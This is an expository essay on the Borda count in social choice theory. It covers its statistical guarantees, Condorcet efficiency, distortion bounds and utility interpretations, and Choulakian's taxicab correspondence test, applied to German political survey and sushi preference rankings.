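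Plurality voting needs a number of ballots that grows exponentially with the number of items, m, because it ranks even the weakest items by how often they come first. With ten items and p = 0.75, the ninth item comes first on about one ballot in 9,800 and the tenth on about one in 29,500. More accurate voters put these items first even less often, so plurality then needs more ballots.

The Borda count uses every position on the ballot, and Caragiannis and colleagues prove that it needs at most on the order of m² ln(m/ε) votes. As ballots accumulate, an item's average score approaches its expected value, and in the model the expected scores of two neighbours in the true order differ by at least (1 − 1/r)/2. The number of votes actually needed is probably well below the bound, because the proof allows for voters who misplace an item by nearly the whole length of the list, which is extremely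 rare in Mallows' model.

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, drop Mallows' model and allow any table of probabilities that one item beats another. People compare each pair c times on average, and the method ranks the items by the number of comparisons they win. Shah and Wainwright call this the Copeland method, but it counts individual comparisons rather than majorities, so it is the Borda count for pairwise data. Let β_j now stand for the expected number of wins when item j meets each of the others once. If the kth and (k + 1)th items on this scale are at least 8√(m ln m/c) apart, counting wins identifies the correct top k items with an error probability of at most 1/m¹⁴. For ten items and a gap of 1, this condition requires about 1,470 comparisons per pair. If the gap is only a seventh of √(m ln m/c), then with at least seven items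 and enough comparisons, every method fails at least one time in seven on some tables. No other method can therefore reduce the required gap by more than a constant factor.

Shah and Wainwright's result is compatible with the advantage of Kemeny's rule, because they require a method to work on every table with a given gap, while Kemeny's rule benefits when every pair has the same probability p of a correct comparison. In that case, two neighbours in the true order have the same chances against everyone else, so their β values differ only by the 2p − 1 from their own contest. Random variation in their other contests can hide this gap, and by the formula above counting needs on the order of m ln m comparisons per pair. Taking a majority on each pair separately needs only on the order of ln m.

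Their result also has limited bearing on whether a latent order exists, because they define the correct order as the order of β in the underlying probabilities, and counting wins is bound to approach that order. This order matches an independent order of quality under *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that an item higher in the true order is at least as likely as a lower one to beat any third item. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition, and so does any other model in which the chance of winning rises with the difference in quality.

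Counting is robust because it assumes so little about the data. Shah and Wainwright compared it with the spectral MLE, a more elaborate method that assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Counting was several orders of magnitude faster, and the spectral MLE did poorly on data that did not fit its model. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) extends the analysis to people who each rank a small subset of the items, and again finds that success depends on the gap between the last item chosen and the first one left out.

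### How far the Borda order can be from Kemeny's

Kemeny's ranking is hard to compute, so people often use the Borda order as a quick substitute. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra prove in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking* that the Borda order has at most five times as many pairwise disagreements with the ballots as Kemeny's ranking.

Their proof compares each item's place in a proposed order, counted as the number of items above it, with the average number of items above it on the ballots, which is m − 1 − β_j. The order's *displacement* is the sum of the absolute differences between these two numbers over all items. It is at most twice the order's average number of disagreements per voter, because an item can be out of place only if voters disagree with the order about it, and each disagreement involves two items. If Kemeny's ranking has an average of D disagreements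 per voter, its displacement is therefore at most 2D. The Borda order has the smallest displacement of any order, so its displacement is also at most 2D. Items therefore move a total of at most 4D places between the two orders. Moving items adds no more disagreements per voter than the number of places they move, so the Borda order has at most D + 4D = 5D disagreements per voter.

For the five voters, the ratio of disagreements is only 1.25. Coppersmith and colleagues construct cases with a ratio arbitrarily close to 5, but these are not collections of rankings. Each is a single tournament, in which one item in each pair beats the other, and it contains many cycles.

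With rankings, the ratio can still come close to 2. Suppose 100 voters agree on the order of 1,000 items, but 99 of them put another item, A, first and one puts it last. Kemeny's ranking puts A first, with 1,000 disagreements, all from the dissenter. On the Borda scale, ten items finish above A. The 99 voters then each disagree with the order on ten pairs and the dissenter disagrees on 990, for a total of 1,980.

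A guarantee of a factor of five is weak, since choosing the voter's ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the others guarantees a factor of two. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2006) give a method that gets as close to Kemeny's total as one likes in polynomial time, although the time grows as the required accuracy increases. The Borda order's advantages are that it is simple and that, in data with a clear order, it usually comes much closer to Kemeny's total than the bound guarantees.

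### Random electorates

If there is no true order to find, a supporter of majority rule can still judge the Borda count by how often it elects the Condorcet winner. A rule's *Condorcet efficiency* is the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which the rule elects that candidate. This share depends on how the ballots are generated. The usual starting assumption is *impartial culture*, in which each voter independently picks one of the m! rankings with equal probability.

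Merlin, Tataru and Valognes (2000), in *On the likelihood of Condorcet's profiles*, give results for three candidates and a large electorate under this assumption. A Condorcet winner exists in 91.2 per cent of elections. Plurality voting elects that candidate in 69.1 per cent of all elections, so its efficiency is 76 per cent. The Borda count's efficiency is about 90 per cent. Gehrlein and Fishburn had already derived a formula for all three-candidate scoring rules and found that the Borda count has the highest efficiency.

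In Condorcet's example, every scoring rule elects the same candidate, who is not the Condorcet winner. Merlin and colleagues also calculated that this happens in 1.8 per cent of elections. In about half of all elections, every scoring rule elects the Condorcet winner.

Saari's decomposition explains why the Borda count does best here. In a large impartial electorate, the basic, reversal and cyclic parts of the profile vary independently. The reversal part is therefore unrelated to the majorities, and it adds random error to every scoring rule except the Borda count.

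Van Newenhizen (1992), in *The Borda Method Is Most Likely to Respect the Condorcet Principle*, extended the result to any number of candidates and reported that it also holds for other "uniform-like" distributions. Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker (2005), in *Which Scoring Rule Maximizes Condorcet Efficiency Under Iac?*, contradicted the second claim. They studied *impartial anonymous culture*, in which every possible division of the voters among the rankings is equally likely. They solved the case of three candidates and a large electorate exactly and found that the best scoring rule is not the Borda count.

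Under impartial culture, two voters choose independently among six rankings, so they agree one time in six. Under impartial anonymous culture, every division of the voters among the rankings is equally likely, without regard to who is who. Two voters can be divided among six rankings in 21 ways, and they agree in 6 of these, so they agree two times in seven. The voters are then not independent, and neither are the parts of the profile, so the reversal part can carry some information about the majorities.

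Efficiency falls as the number of candidates rises. Vandercruyssen (1999), in *Analysis of voting procedures in one-seat elections*, simulated 16 procedures and found the Borda count about 85 per cent efficient. When voters choose at random, many of the failures are near-ties. With 1,000 such voters, two candidates' votes in a head-to-head contest typically differ by only about 32, so a missed Condorcet winner may have won its closest contest by a few votes.

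### Voters who resemble one another

Real voters don't choose their rankings at random, and most kinds of resemblance among them raise the Borda count's efficiency. One way to model resemblance is to draw rankings from an urn and, after each draw, put the ranking back with α extra copies. With α = 0 this is impartial culture, and a larger α makes later voters more likely to repeat earlier voters' rankings. Merlin and colleagues report that efficiency rises with α and also when preferences are single-peaked, which with three candidates means there is one candidate nobody ranks last. They also mention a model based on voters' utilities in which the Borda and Condorcet winners are almost always the same in a large electorate. They conclude that impartial culture is an extreme case and gives low estimates of the Borda count's efficiency.

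Abstention badly reduces the efficiency of plurality, antiplurality and the Borda count when voters are independent. In *The Significant Impact of Abstentions on Election Outcomes*, Gehrlein and Lepelley (2018) find that some dependence among voters improves the results of all three.

Spatial models give voters and candidates positions on a set of issues, and each voter ranks the candidates by how close their positions are to the voter's own. Accurate Democracy reproduces figures from simulations that Chamberlin and Cohen published in 1978, with four candidates, four issues and either 21 or 1,000 voters. The spread of the candidates was low, medium or high. The table shows Condorcet efficiency in per cent for 1,000 voters. Hare's rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, and Coombs's rule repeatedly eliminates the one with the most last places.

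| Rule | Impartial culture | Low spread | Medium spread | High spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coombs | 91 | 81 | 99 | 99 |
| Borda | 89 | 85 | 86 | 97 |
| Hare | 92 | 32 | 60 | 84 |
| Plurality | 69 | 27 | 33 | 70 |

Hare and Coombs both beat the Borda count under impartial culture. That doesn't contradict the theorems, which compare the Borda count only with other scoring rules. The Borda count's efficiency varies least of the four rules, staying between 85 and 97 per cent, while Hare's rule falls to 32 per cent and plurality to 27 when the candidates are bunched together. With 21 voters, the Borda figures are 86, 83, 83 and 92 per cent. In these simulations, structure in the electorate doesn't always raise the Borda count's efficiency, but it never lowers it much.

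However, an average over many simulated elections does not guarantee that the Borda count will choose the Condorcet winner in a particular electorate. If 60 per cent of voters rank A≻B≻C and 40 per cent rank B≻C≻A, as in the five-voter profile, the Borda count chooses B rather than the Condorcet winner, A, no matter how many people vote.

A large electorate that divides like this is also evidence against a single true order with random errors. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the Borda order and the majorities must agree once there are enough votes. If A were truly above B, A would do at least as well as B against C, but 60 per cent of voters prefer A to C, while all voters prefer B to C. If B were truly above A, at least half of the voters would prefer B to A, but only 40 per cent do.

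## Whether Borda scores measure strength of preference

Using β to measure strength of preference assumes that every step down a ballot is the same loss of *utility*, the economists' term for how much a voter values an item. If that is true, the item with the highest β also has the highest average utility. Borda and Laplace both gave reasons for the assumption.

### Two arguments for equal steps

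Borda made the steps between adjacent places equal because, on the ballot A≻B≻C, "one has no reason to say" that the voter meant to put B nearer to A or to C. He applied the same reasoning to longer lists. He gave a place the same value on every ballot for a separate reason, "the supposed equality among all the electors".

The argument for equal steps works for expected values if B's possible positions are symmetric about the midpoint between its neighbours. Each item's expected utility is then the average of the two beside it, so the steps are equal. But not knowing which neighbour B is closer to doesn't establish that symmetry. De Grazia (1953), who translated the memoir in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System*, regards the equal intervals as a postulate and notes that other postulates would give other weights.

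The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the same points differently in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He imagined that each voter draws balls from an urn for each candidate, in proportion to the candidate's merit. If voters reported these numbers, the candidate with the largest sum would be the assembly's choice. Since voters report only an order, Laplace treated every combination of numbers that fits the order as equally possible and averaged the numbers for each place. The averages are proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on, counting up from last place.

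In modern terms, a voter's utilities for the m items are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. These numbers cut the interval into m + 1 pieces. By symmetry, each piece has the same expected length, 1/(m + 1), so an item with r others below it has an expected utility of (r + 1)/(m + 1). With three items, the expected utilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4.

Laplace showed how much depends on the starting assumption. When an assembly chooses among propositions of which only one can be true, a voter's balls represent probabilities and must add up to a fixed total. Averaging over all the combinations that fit the voter's order now gives last place 1/m. The next place up gets 1/(m − 1) more, the one above that gets 1/(m − 2) more, and so on. With three propositions the values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, which rescale to 0, 1 and 3 points, so the top step is twice as large as the bottom one.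 In the five-voter profile, B then loses its lead and ties with A at 9 points each.

### An average of percentiles

β has an exact interpretation that needs no assumption about the steps. Let u_ij be the utility of item j to voter i, and let F_i(x) be the share of the m items on the list that voter i values at x or less. F_i(u_ij) is then the item's percentile in that voter's own utilities, written as a fraction. The items it counts are j itself and the r_ij items below it, so

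F_i(u_ij) = (r_ij + 1)/m.

Item j's average percentile over the voters is (β_j + 1)/m. In the five-voter profile, the average percentiles are 0.73 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.47 for C. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this identity, in which an item's Borda count is the average chance that it is preferred to an item picked at random from the list.

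Average utility is the mean of u_ij, and β is a rescaled mean of F_i(u_ij), so they differ only by F_i. F_i gives every voter the same range, from 1/m for the bottom item to 1 for the top one, whether the voter is passionate or nearly indifferent. It also measures each item against the others on the list, so adding or removing items changes the percentiles even if nobody's utilities change.

If a voter's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, F_i is S-shaped. It is steep in the middle, where there are many items, and flat at the ends. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count therefore gives less weight to extreme utilities than an average would. They say this may give too little weight to a minority with a great deal at stake, but that a rule that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

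### The same rankings with different averages

Suppose all five voters value their top item at 1 and their bottom item at 0, and the two who rank B≻C≻A value C at 0.5. The average utilities still depend on how much the other three value B, their middle item.

| Value of B to the three voters | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
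| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The ballots are the same in every row. In the middle row, where the steps really are equal, the averages are half of the β values. B has a higher average than A if the three voters value B at more than 1/3, and a lower one if they value it at less than 1/3.

Even with equal steps on every ballot, Borda scores would not measure strength of preference if some voters cared more than others. Suppose the three voters value B at 0.5, but the two dissenters have less at stake, so their utilities run only from 0 to w. Total utility is then 3 for A and 1.5 + 2w for B, so A has the higher average whenever w is below 0.75.

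Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also prove that the Borda order can be wrong even when, in every pair, the majority prefers the item with the higher average utility. In the bottom row of the table, for example, the average utilities and the head-to-head majorities both rank A above B above C, but the Borda count puts B first.

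### When the Borda count maximises average utility

If the utilities are unknown, we can still choose the rule with the highest *expected* average utility. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, solve this problem for voters whose utilities are all independent draws from one distribution. A voter's expected utility for an item then depends only on the place that voter gives it, not on the other ballots. An item's expected total is the sum of these values over the ballots. So for any number of voters, the best rule based on rankings is a scoring rule whose points are the expected utilities of the places.

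For a uniform distribution, the points are Laplace's 1, 2, 3, so the Borda count is optimal. Other distributions change the steps:

- If low utilities are more common than high ones, the steps should be larger near the top, which moves the rule towards plurality voting. An exponential distribution gives the 3, 1 and 0 points that Laplace found for three rival propositions.
- If high utilities are more common, the steps should be larger near the bottom, which moves the rule towards antiplurality.
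- A normal distribution calls for larger steps at both ends. With ten items, the step from second place to first should be 2.2 times the step from sixth to fifth.
- If voters tend to love or hate items, the largest steps should be in the middle.

With three items, any symmetric distribution gives equal steps, because the expected value of the middle item is the centre of the distribution. So for short lists, the Borda count requires much less than a uniform distribution, but the distribution must not be skewed. Someone with a sample of voters' utilities could also estimate the points instead of assuming them, using the methods in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* by Boutilier and colleagues.

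The best choice of points depends on the aim as well as on the distribution of utilities. Apesteguia and colleagues derive approximate rules for two aims: choosing the item that is best for whoever gains least from it, and choosing the item that is best for whoever gains most. With three items and uniform utilities, their formulas give 4, 3 and 0 points for the first aim and 4, 1 and 0 for the second. A wins the earlier five-voter example under the second set of points.

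The Borda count's *effectiveness* indicates how much is lost by using only rankings. Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, defined a rule's effectiveness as its expected gain in utility over picking an item at random, divided by the largest possible gain. With m items, uniform utilities and a large electorate, the Borda count's effectiveness is √(m/(m + 1)). The table gives percentages from endolith's transcribed extracts, *Some quotes from Weber (1978)*.

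| Items | Plurality | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 89.4 |
| 6 | 60.6 | 92.6 |
| 10 | 49.8 | 95.3 |

The Borda count approaches 100 per cent as the list grows. This follows from the percentile identity, because an item's percentile is nearly the same as its utility when utilities are uniform and the list is long.

With three items, a system without rankings does slightly better, at 87.5 per cent. Each voter votes either for one item or against one. A voter does best to vote for the favourite if the middle item is closer to the bottom one, and against the bottom item if the middle one is closer to the top. These ballots omit part of the ranking but show which neighbour the middle item is closer to, which Borda ballots do not record.

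Both optimality results assume in advance that no item is better than another. This is a severe restriction for a large electorate, because it implies that every β would be close to the midpoint. With 5,000 voters and ten items, β would typically differ from the midpoint of 4.5 by only about 0.04, so the assumption doesn't fit a survey with clear favourites.

A theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues covers items that do differ in quality. Suppose each voter's utility for an item is the item's average utility plus independent noise with the same distribution for every item. The votes then satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so in a large electorate the order of β matches the order of average utility, provided that even a small difference in average utility shifts some votes. The assumption about noise fails when some items divide people more than others. For example, in the top row of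 the five-voter table, B is worth 0.9 or 1 to everyone, while A is worth 1 to some and 0 to the rest.

### The worst case

*Distortion* measures how bad a rule's choice can be when nothing is known about the distribution of utilities. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced it in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (2006). A rule's distortion is the highest average utility of any item divided by the average utility of the item the rule picks, in the worst case over all profiles and all the utilities that fit them. In most work on the subject, each voter's utilities add up to 1, so that one voter can't outweigh all the others.

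Some distortion is unavoidable. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which half the voters prefer A to B and half prefer B to A. If the rule picks A, A's supporters may value both items at 1/2 while B's supporters value B at 1 and A at 0. The average values are then 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B, a ratio of 3.

For the Borda count, the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose A, B and C each get a third of the first places and share the lower places evenly, while D comes second on every ballot. D wins with a β of 2, against 1.33 for each of the others. If the voters care only about their favourites, the average utility is 0 for D and 1/3 for each of the others. But if they value D almost as much as their favourites and the other two at nothing, D averages nearly 1/2 and the others about 1/6, so D is the best choice.

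Plurality voting does better by this standard. At least 1/m of the voters rank its winner first, and a voter's top item is worth at least 1/m to that voter, so the winner's average utility is at least 1/m². No item's average utility can exceed 1, so the distortion is at most m². Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule without a random element can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For ten items, however, this guarantees only that the distortion is at most 100. Plurality has this guarantee because it counts only first places, which are the only places that must carry some utility. This is a weak reason to prefer it when voters also care about their lower choices.

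The comparison between the Borda count and plurality reverses if voters make mistakes. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) assumes that each voter has a utility between 0 and 1 for each item and ranks x above y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−bd)), where d is the utility of x minus the utility of y, and b is larger for more accurate voters. In a large electorate, the Borda count's distortion is at most b(1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)), whatever the number of items. For b = 5 this is about 5.1, while plurality's distortion with 100 items can reach about 49.

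Mistakes help because voters make more of them when they care less, so the share of votes for x over y carries information about strength of preference. If b is small, the chance of ranking x above y is close to 1/2 + bd/4. Adding this up over an item's rivals gives

β_j ≈ (m − 1)/2 + (bm/4) × (average utility of j − average utility of all m items).

In that case, the gaps in β are proportional to the gaps in average utility. This no longer holds when voters are very accurate, because they rank two items the same way whether the difference is small or large. The bound on distortion therefore grows without limit as b increases.

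### Distances between voters and items

Another version of the problem uses spatial models like those described earlier, in which the best item has the smallest average distance from the voters. Distortion is then the chosen item's average distance divided by the best item's.

The five-voter profile fits this picture if A and B are one unit apart, C is right next to B, the three voters who favour A are at A itself, and the other two are just over halfway from A to B. The average distance is then about 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, so the Borda count picks an item four times as far away as the best one. The two voters in the middle hardly care which item wins, but each of them gives B a two-point lead over A. Electing A would also carry a risk, because the voters could have the same rankings if the two were at B and the three were just under halfway from A to B. The averages would then be about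 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, making A 2.3 times as far away as B.

*Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) lists the limits for any number of voters. The Borda count and plurality both have a distortion of 2m − 1 for m items, which is 19 for ten items. Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head victories, has a distortion of 5, and the best rule without a random element achieves 3. Skowron and Elkind proved that every scoring rule's distortion grows with the number of items, so changing the points given for each rank can't close the gap entirely.

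Goyal and Sarmasarkar also find that noise in voters' rankings lowers the Borda count's distortion. In their model, the odds that a voter ranks x above y equal the ratio of the voter's distance from y to their distance from x, raised to the power θ. For θ between 1 and 2, the distortion stays below a fixed limit however many options, m, are on the list. For larger θ, it grows in proportion to m^(1 − 2/θ), which approaches the noiseless result as θ increases.

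These figures describe the worst-case arrangement of voters and items, which may be rare. Merrill (1984) simulated elections, some with spatial models, in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*. The Borda count did well both at electing Condorcet winners and at achieving high average utility, and plurality did poorly at both.

### Items ranked in between

Maskin objects to asking voters for their utilities because no experiment can check the answers. Offering someone a choice between x and y can test whether they prefer x, but there is no such test for how strongly they prefer it. Choices between lotteries yield numbers, but those numbers reflect attitudes to risk. Voters would also have a reason to exaggerate, even with only two options. He therefore looks for evidence of strength in their rankings.

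His argument concerns an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes x, y and z, so swapping their names would not change the probabilities of any set of utilities. For any three utility values, high, middle and low, a voter who ranks z between x and y gives x and y the high and low values. A voter who ranks z below both gives them the high and middle values, which are closer together. Every assignment of values to items is equally likely, so the expected gap between x and y is larger when z is between them. This supports Maskin's modified independence condition, which lets a rule use the number of items between x and y.

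For three items, the same assumption implies that a two-place lead is worth exactly twice a one-place lead on average, as in Borda's scoring, whatever the distribution of utilities. When z is not between x and y, it is equally likely to be above or below them, so the gap between x and y is equally likely to be the top step or the bottom step. The average of the two steps is half the distance from top to bottom. The observer can't tell whether the top step is larger than the bottom one. Apesteguia and colleagues' result shows that someone who knows it is larger could do better with unequal points.

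A single voter's Borda scores are weak evidence of how strongly that voter prefers one item to another. Laplace assumed that each voter's utilities for the items are independent and uniform. Under that assumption, if one voter ranks three items with x and y next to each other and another voter ranks z between them, the first voter has the larger gap in utility between x and y one time in five. Averaging over many voters removes this kind of error.

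It doesn't remove errors that come from the choice of items, and Nehring's objection about copies of B with a few pennies thrown away is based on such errors. Adding these copies lowers A's percentile on the ballots of B's supporters without changing anyone's utilities. An observer who knows what the copies are can't treat the names as interchangeable, so Maskin's inference doesn't apply to them.

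Maskin replies that a society adopts a voting rule before it knows which items the rule will apply to. At that point, any item could turn out to have any role, even if the items differ in a particular election. This is a reasonable defence of the Borda count as a general rule when the lists are drawn up independently of it. The defence is much weaker when someone who knows the rule can add items to the list, and it doesn't help a person who is inferring strength of preference from one particular scale and can see what the items are. For the two voters who rank B≻C≻A, C's position is some evidence that they strongly prefer B to A if C is a separate option, but almost none if C is a slightly worse version of B.

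## Testing on survey rankings whether one scale fits everyone

Since β alone can't reveal groups of voters with opposed rankings, Choulakian and Allard look for them in the full score table. They use *taxicab correspondence analysis*, a method related to principal component analysis that adds up absolute values instead of squares. If the voters don't all lean the same way along one scale, Choulakian and Allard divide them into groups, each with its own scale.

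### How the test works

Choulakian (2014), in *Taxicab Correspondence Analysis of Ratings and Rankings*, applied the method to rankings. It has four steps.

1. Add a row to the score table. For each item, the new row holds the sum of its reverse scores, where a reverse score is the number of items that a voter places above it. The entry for item j is n(m − 1) − nβ_j.
2. Centre the table. Subtracting the midpoint (m − 1)/2 from every score makes each voter's row sum to zero. The added row, centred in the same way, becomes the negative of all the voters' rows added together.
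3. Give every voter and every item a sign, +1 or −1, but fix the sign of the added row at −1. Multiply each entry by the signs of its row and column, add up the results, and choose the signs that make this sum as large as possible.
4. See whether any voter has the same sign as the added row.

The added row contains a reversed copy of every voter's scores, so a voter with a plus sign counts twice and a voter with a minus sign cancels out. Choosing the signs therefore amounts to choosing a set of voters. If the set has k members, and β is now the scale of those k people alone, the sum equals

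2k × (the sum of |β_j − (m − 1)/2| over all items).

The method thus looks for a large set of voters with a widely spread scale. If the best set is the whole sample, the position of item j on the first axis is 2β_j/(m − 1) − 1. This is the item's average centred score divided by its highest possible value, so it runs from −1 for an item that everyone puts last to 1 for an item that everyone puts first. It is the Borda scale with a different zero and unit, so the test only checks whether all the voters belong on the same scale and adds no information about the items beyond β.

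The signs also divide the items into an upper and a lower block. A voter gets a plus sign if they give the upper block more points than it would get on average. In the five-voter profile, with three voters for A≻B≻C and two for B≻C≻A, we can take A and B as the upper block and C as the lower one. The centred scores for A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1 from the first three voters and −1, 1 and 0 from the other two. The other two give the upper block its average, so the sum is 12 with or without them. Choulakian's definition of a group that passes allows voters with a value of zero, but the sign rule in the calculation treats zero as negative. This conflict affects the results of one of the surveys below.

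If some voters fall on the side of the added row, the analyst removes them, repeats the analysis on the rest, and then analyses the removed voters separately. Choulakian justifies the removal by the law of contradiction, since nobody can agree with both a set of rankings and their reversal.

Unless there are ties, repeating the analysis after one removal always leaves a group that passes, because the set of voters that gives the largest sum in the whole sample also gives the largest sum among its own members. This is true of any data, including rankings drawn at random. A group that passes only after a removal is therefore evidence of a shared latent variable only if it is larger, or has a more widely spread scale, than the selection alone would produce.

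A single dissenter can make a large sample fail the test, so failure isn't strong evidence of rival camps either. Suppose four items have one true order and voters make errors as in Condorcet's model, with p = 0.7. About 6 per cent of voters will give the two best items less than half of the points, and another 19 per cent exactly half.

A whole sample can pass if people are ranking something they have little reason to disagree about. Choulakian (2016), in *Globally Homogenous Mixture Components and Local Heterogeneity of Rank Data*, tested the rankings that 12 assessors gave to 20 potatoes, whose true order was known. All 12 assessors fell on the same side, and β recovered the true order apart from three pairs of neighbours.

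The test is harder to interpret when rankings reflect taste. In Choulakian's 2014 paper, five judges rated ten duck-liver products, and the ratings were turned into rankings. The test marked one judge as deviant. Without that judge, one product drops from third place to fifth. Choulakian prefers the new ranking as more robust, but the removed judge may simply have had different tastes.

### Two measures of how well a group fits

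The *global homogeneity coefficient* compares the spread of a group's scale with the spread that a single ranking would give. Choulakian defines it as the size of the first axis divided by its largest possible value, which is k/(2k − 1) when m is 2k or 2k − 1. For a group that passes, the coefficient equals the sum of |β_j − (m − 1)/2| divided by the same sum for one ranking. With four items, the sum for one ranking is 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 4.

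With an even number of items, a coefficient of 100 per cent means that all the voters put the same half of the items on top, though they may order the items within each half differently. If half of a group ranks A≻B≻C≻D and the other half ranks B≻A≻D≻C, the coefficient is 100 per cent, although the group is evenly split over A and B and over C and D. The test therefore supports the division between the two blocks much more strongly than the order inside them. Choulakian calls disagreements inside a block *local heterogeneity* and looks for them on further axes.

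Choulakian and Allard's *crossing index* measures how much the voters mix the two blocks, adjusted for the blocks' sizes. It is 0 if every voter puts the whole lower block at the bottom, and 100 per cent if the voters' average score is the same for both blocks. If all voters put A first but disagree about the other three items, the index can be 0 while the homogeneity coefficient is only 75 per cent.

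Choulakian and Allard also made the test stricter. They sort the voters on the plus side into clusters by how many points they give to the lower block, then analyse each cluster separately. A cluster is *coherent* if its members all have the same position in this analysis as in the full one. A *coherent group* is the union of the coherent clusters.

### Four political goals in Germany

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued in the 1970s that some younger Europeans ("postmaterialists") cared more about democracy and free speech, while their parents ("materialists") wanted economic security and public order. In a German survey, 2,262 people ranked four aims: maintaining order (A), giving people more say in government decisions (B), fighting rising prices (C) and protecting freedom of speech (D). The β values are 1.97 for A, 1.10 for B, 2.05 for C and 0.88 for D, so the sample as a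 whole leans towards the materialist aims, A and C.

The whole sample fails the test. Choulakian removed the voters who gave 16 of the 24 possible rankings, which left a materialist group. The same analysis of the removed voters produced two more groups and one outlying ranking. The last column of the table gives the coefficient each group would have if its rankings were all equally common.

| Group | Share (%) | A | B | C | D | Coefficient (%) | With equally common rankings (%) |
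|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materialist | 70.95 | 2.38 | 0.72 | 2.36 | 0.54 | 87 | 75 |
| Postmaterialist | 20.07 | 0.35 | 2.17 | 1.71 | 1.77 | 58 | 55 |
| Mixed | 7.65 | 2.47 | 1.99 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 73 | 70 |

Choulakian prints 2.46 and 1.23 for A and D in the mixed group, but the survey's frequencies give 2.47 and 1.27. Only the materialist group is much more homogeneous than the way it was selected guarantees. The other two groups' coefficients would be nearly as high if their members had picked at random among the rankings that define each group.

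Inglehart had classified people whose first two choices were A and C as materialists, those whose first two were B and D as postmaterialists, and everyone else as mixed. Choulakian also finds three groups with these names and concludes that the analysis validates Inglehart's theory for these data, although the groups' members are quite different from Inglehart's.

| Inglehart's group | Choulakian: materialist | Postmaterialist | Mixed | Outlier | Total |
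|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materialist | 1,188 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 (52.5%) |
| Postmaterialist | 0 | 173 | 0 | 0 | 173 (7.7%) |
| Mixed | 417 | 281 | 173 | 30 | 901 (39.8%) |
| Total | 1,605 | 454 | 173 | 30 | 2,262 |

Everyone Inglehart would call a materialist or a postmaterialist is in Choulakian's group of the same name. But Choulakian's mixed group contains fewer than a fifth of the people Inglehart would call mixed. Its members place order near the top and prices near the bottom, whereas Inglehart's mixed group has no clear preference.

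The postmaterialist group doesn't quite fit its name either. Its members are the removed voters who put order third or last. They rate fighting prices, a materialist aim, almost as highly as free speech, and 103 of the 454 put fighting prices first.

The size of the materialist group depends on how ties are treated. Of the voters removed in the first step, 358 give A and C together exactly half of the points. Choulakian reports very small negative values for these voters, but the exact value is zero, so the definition would let them stay. The materialist group would then have 1,963 members, or 87 per cent of the sample, and its coefficient would fall to 71 per cent.

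When Choulakian reduced the rankings to the first two choices, which are all that Inglehart used, the mixed group disappeared and the method found only materialists and postmaterialists. This weakens the claim that the method confirms Inglehart's three groups.

Two earlier analyses used *mixture models*, which assume that the sample combines several types of voter, each with its own typical preferences and random variation. Marcel Croon's 1989 model put 44.9 and 32.6 per cent of the voters in two materialist classes and 22.5 per cent in a postmaterialist class. In Paul Lee and Philip Yu's 2012 model, the shares were 35.2, 44.1 and 20.8 per cent. In both models, one materialist class ranks prices first and the other ranks order first. Lee and Yu concluded that Inglehart's theory was not appropriate in Germany. Choulakian replies that these models hid the mixed group.

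The three analyses of the Inglehart data agree more than their conclusions suggest, and differ mainly over which divisions to call groups. All three find a large materialist majority and a group of 20 to 23 per cent that leans postmaterialist. Choulakian also finds a division between order and prices within the materialist group, on the second and third axes, but treats it as local heterogeneity, whereas the mixture models treat it as two classes.

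The rankings themselves contain better evidence for Inglehart's postmaterialists than the three-group result does. Together, aims A and C can get between 1 and 5 points.

| Points for A and C together | Voters | Possible rankings | Voters per ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,188 | 4 | 297 |
| 4 | 417 | 4 | 104 |
| 3 | 358 | 8 | 45 |
| 2 | 126 | 4 | 32 |
| 1 | 173 | 4 | 43 |

If everyone shared one materialist order and differed only by errors of Condorcet's kind, the last row should have fewer voters than the row above it. It has more, so a distinct minority probably puts both liberal aims first. On this evidence the minority is small, perhaps closer to Inglehart's 8 per cent than to the 20 per cent of the other analyses.

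### Ten kinds of sushi

In the survey of 5,000 people's sushi preferences mentioned at the start, the first axis puts cucumber roll, egg, squid and tuna roll in the lower block and the other six kinds in the upper block. A voter can give the four lower items a combined total from 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 points to 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 = 30, so there are 25 possible clusters, and the midpoint of 18 is neutral.

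The seven clusters with totals from 6 to 12 are coherent. The first consists of 314 people who put all four lower items at the bottom. The eighth cluster, 335 people with a total of 13, is not coherent. Its members lean the same way as the other seven clusters in the full analysis, but when Choulakian and Allard analysed them alone, the best division of the items was five against five. The first coherent group therefore consists of the first seven clusters, which have 2,418 members, or 48.36 per cent of the sample.

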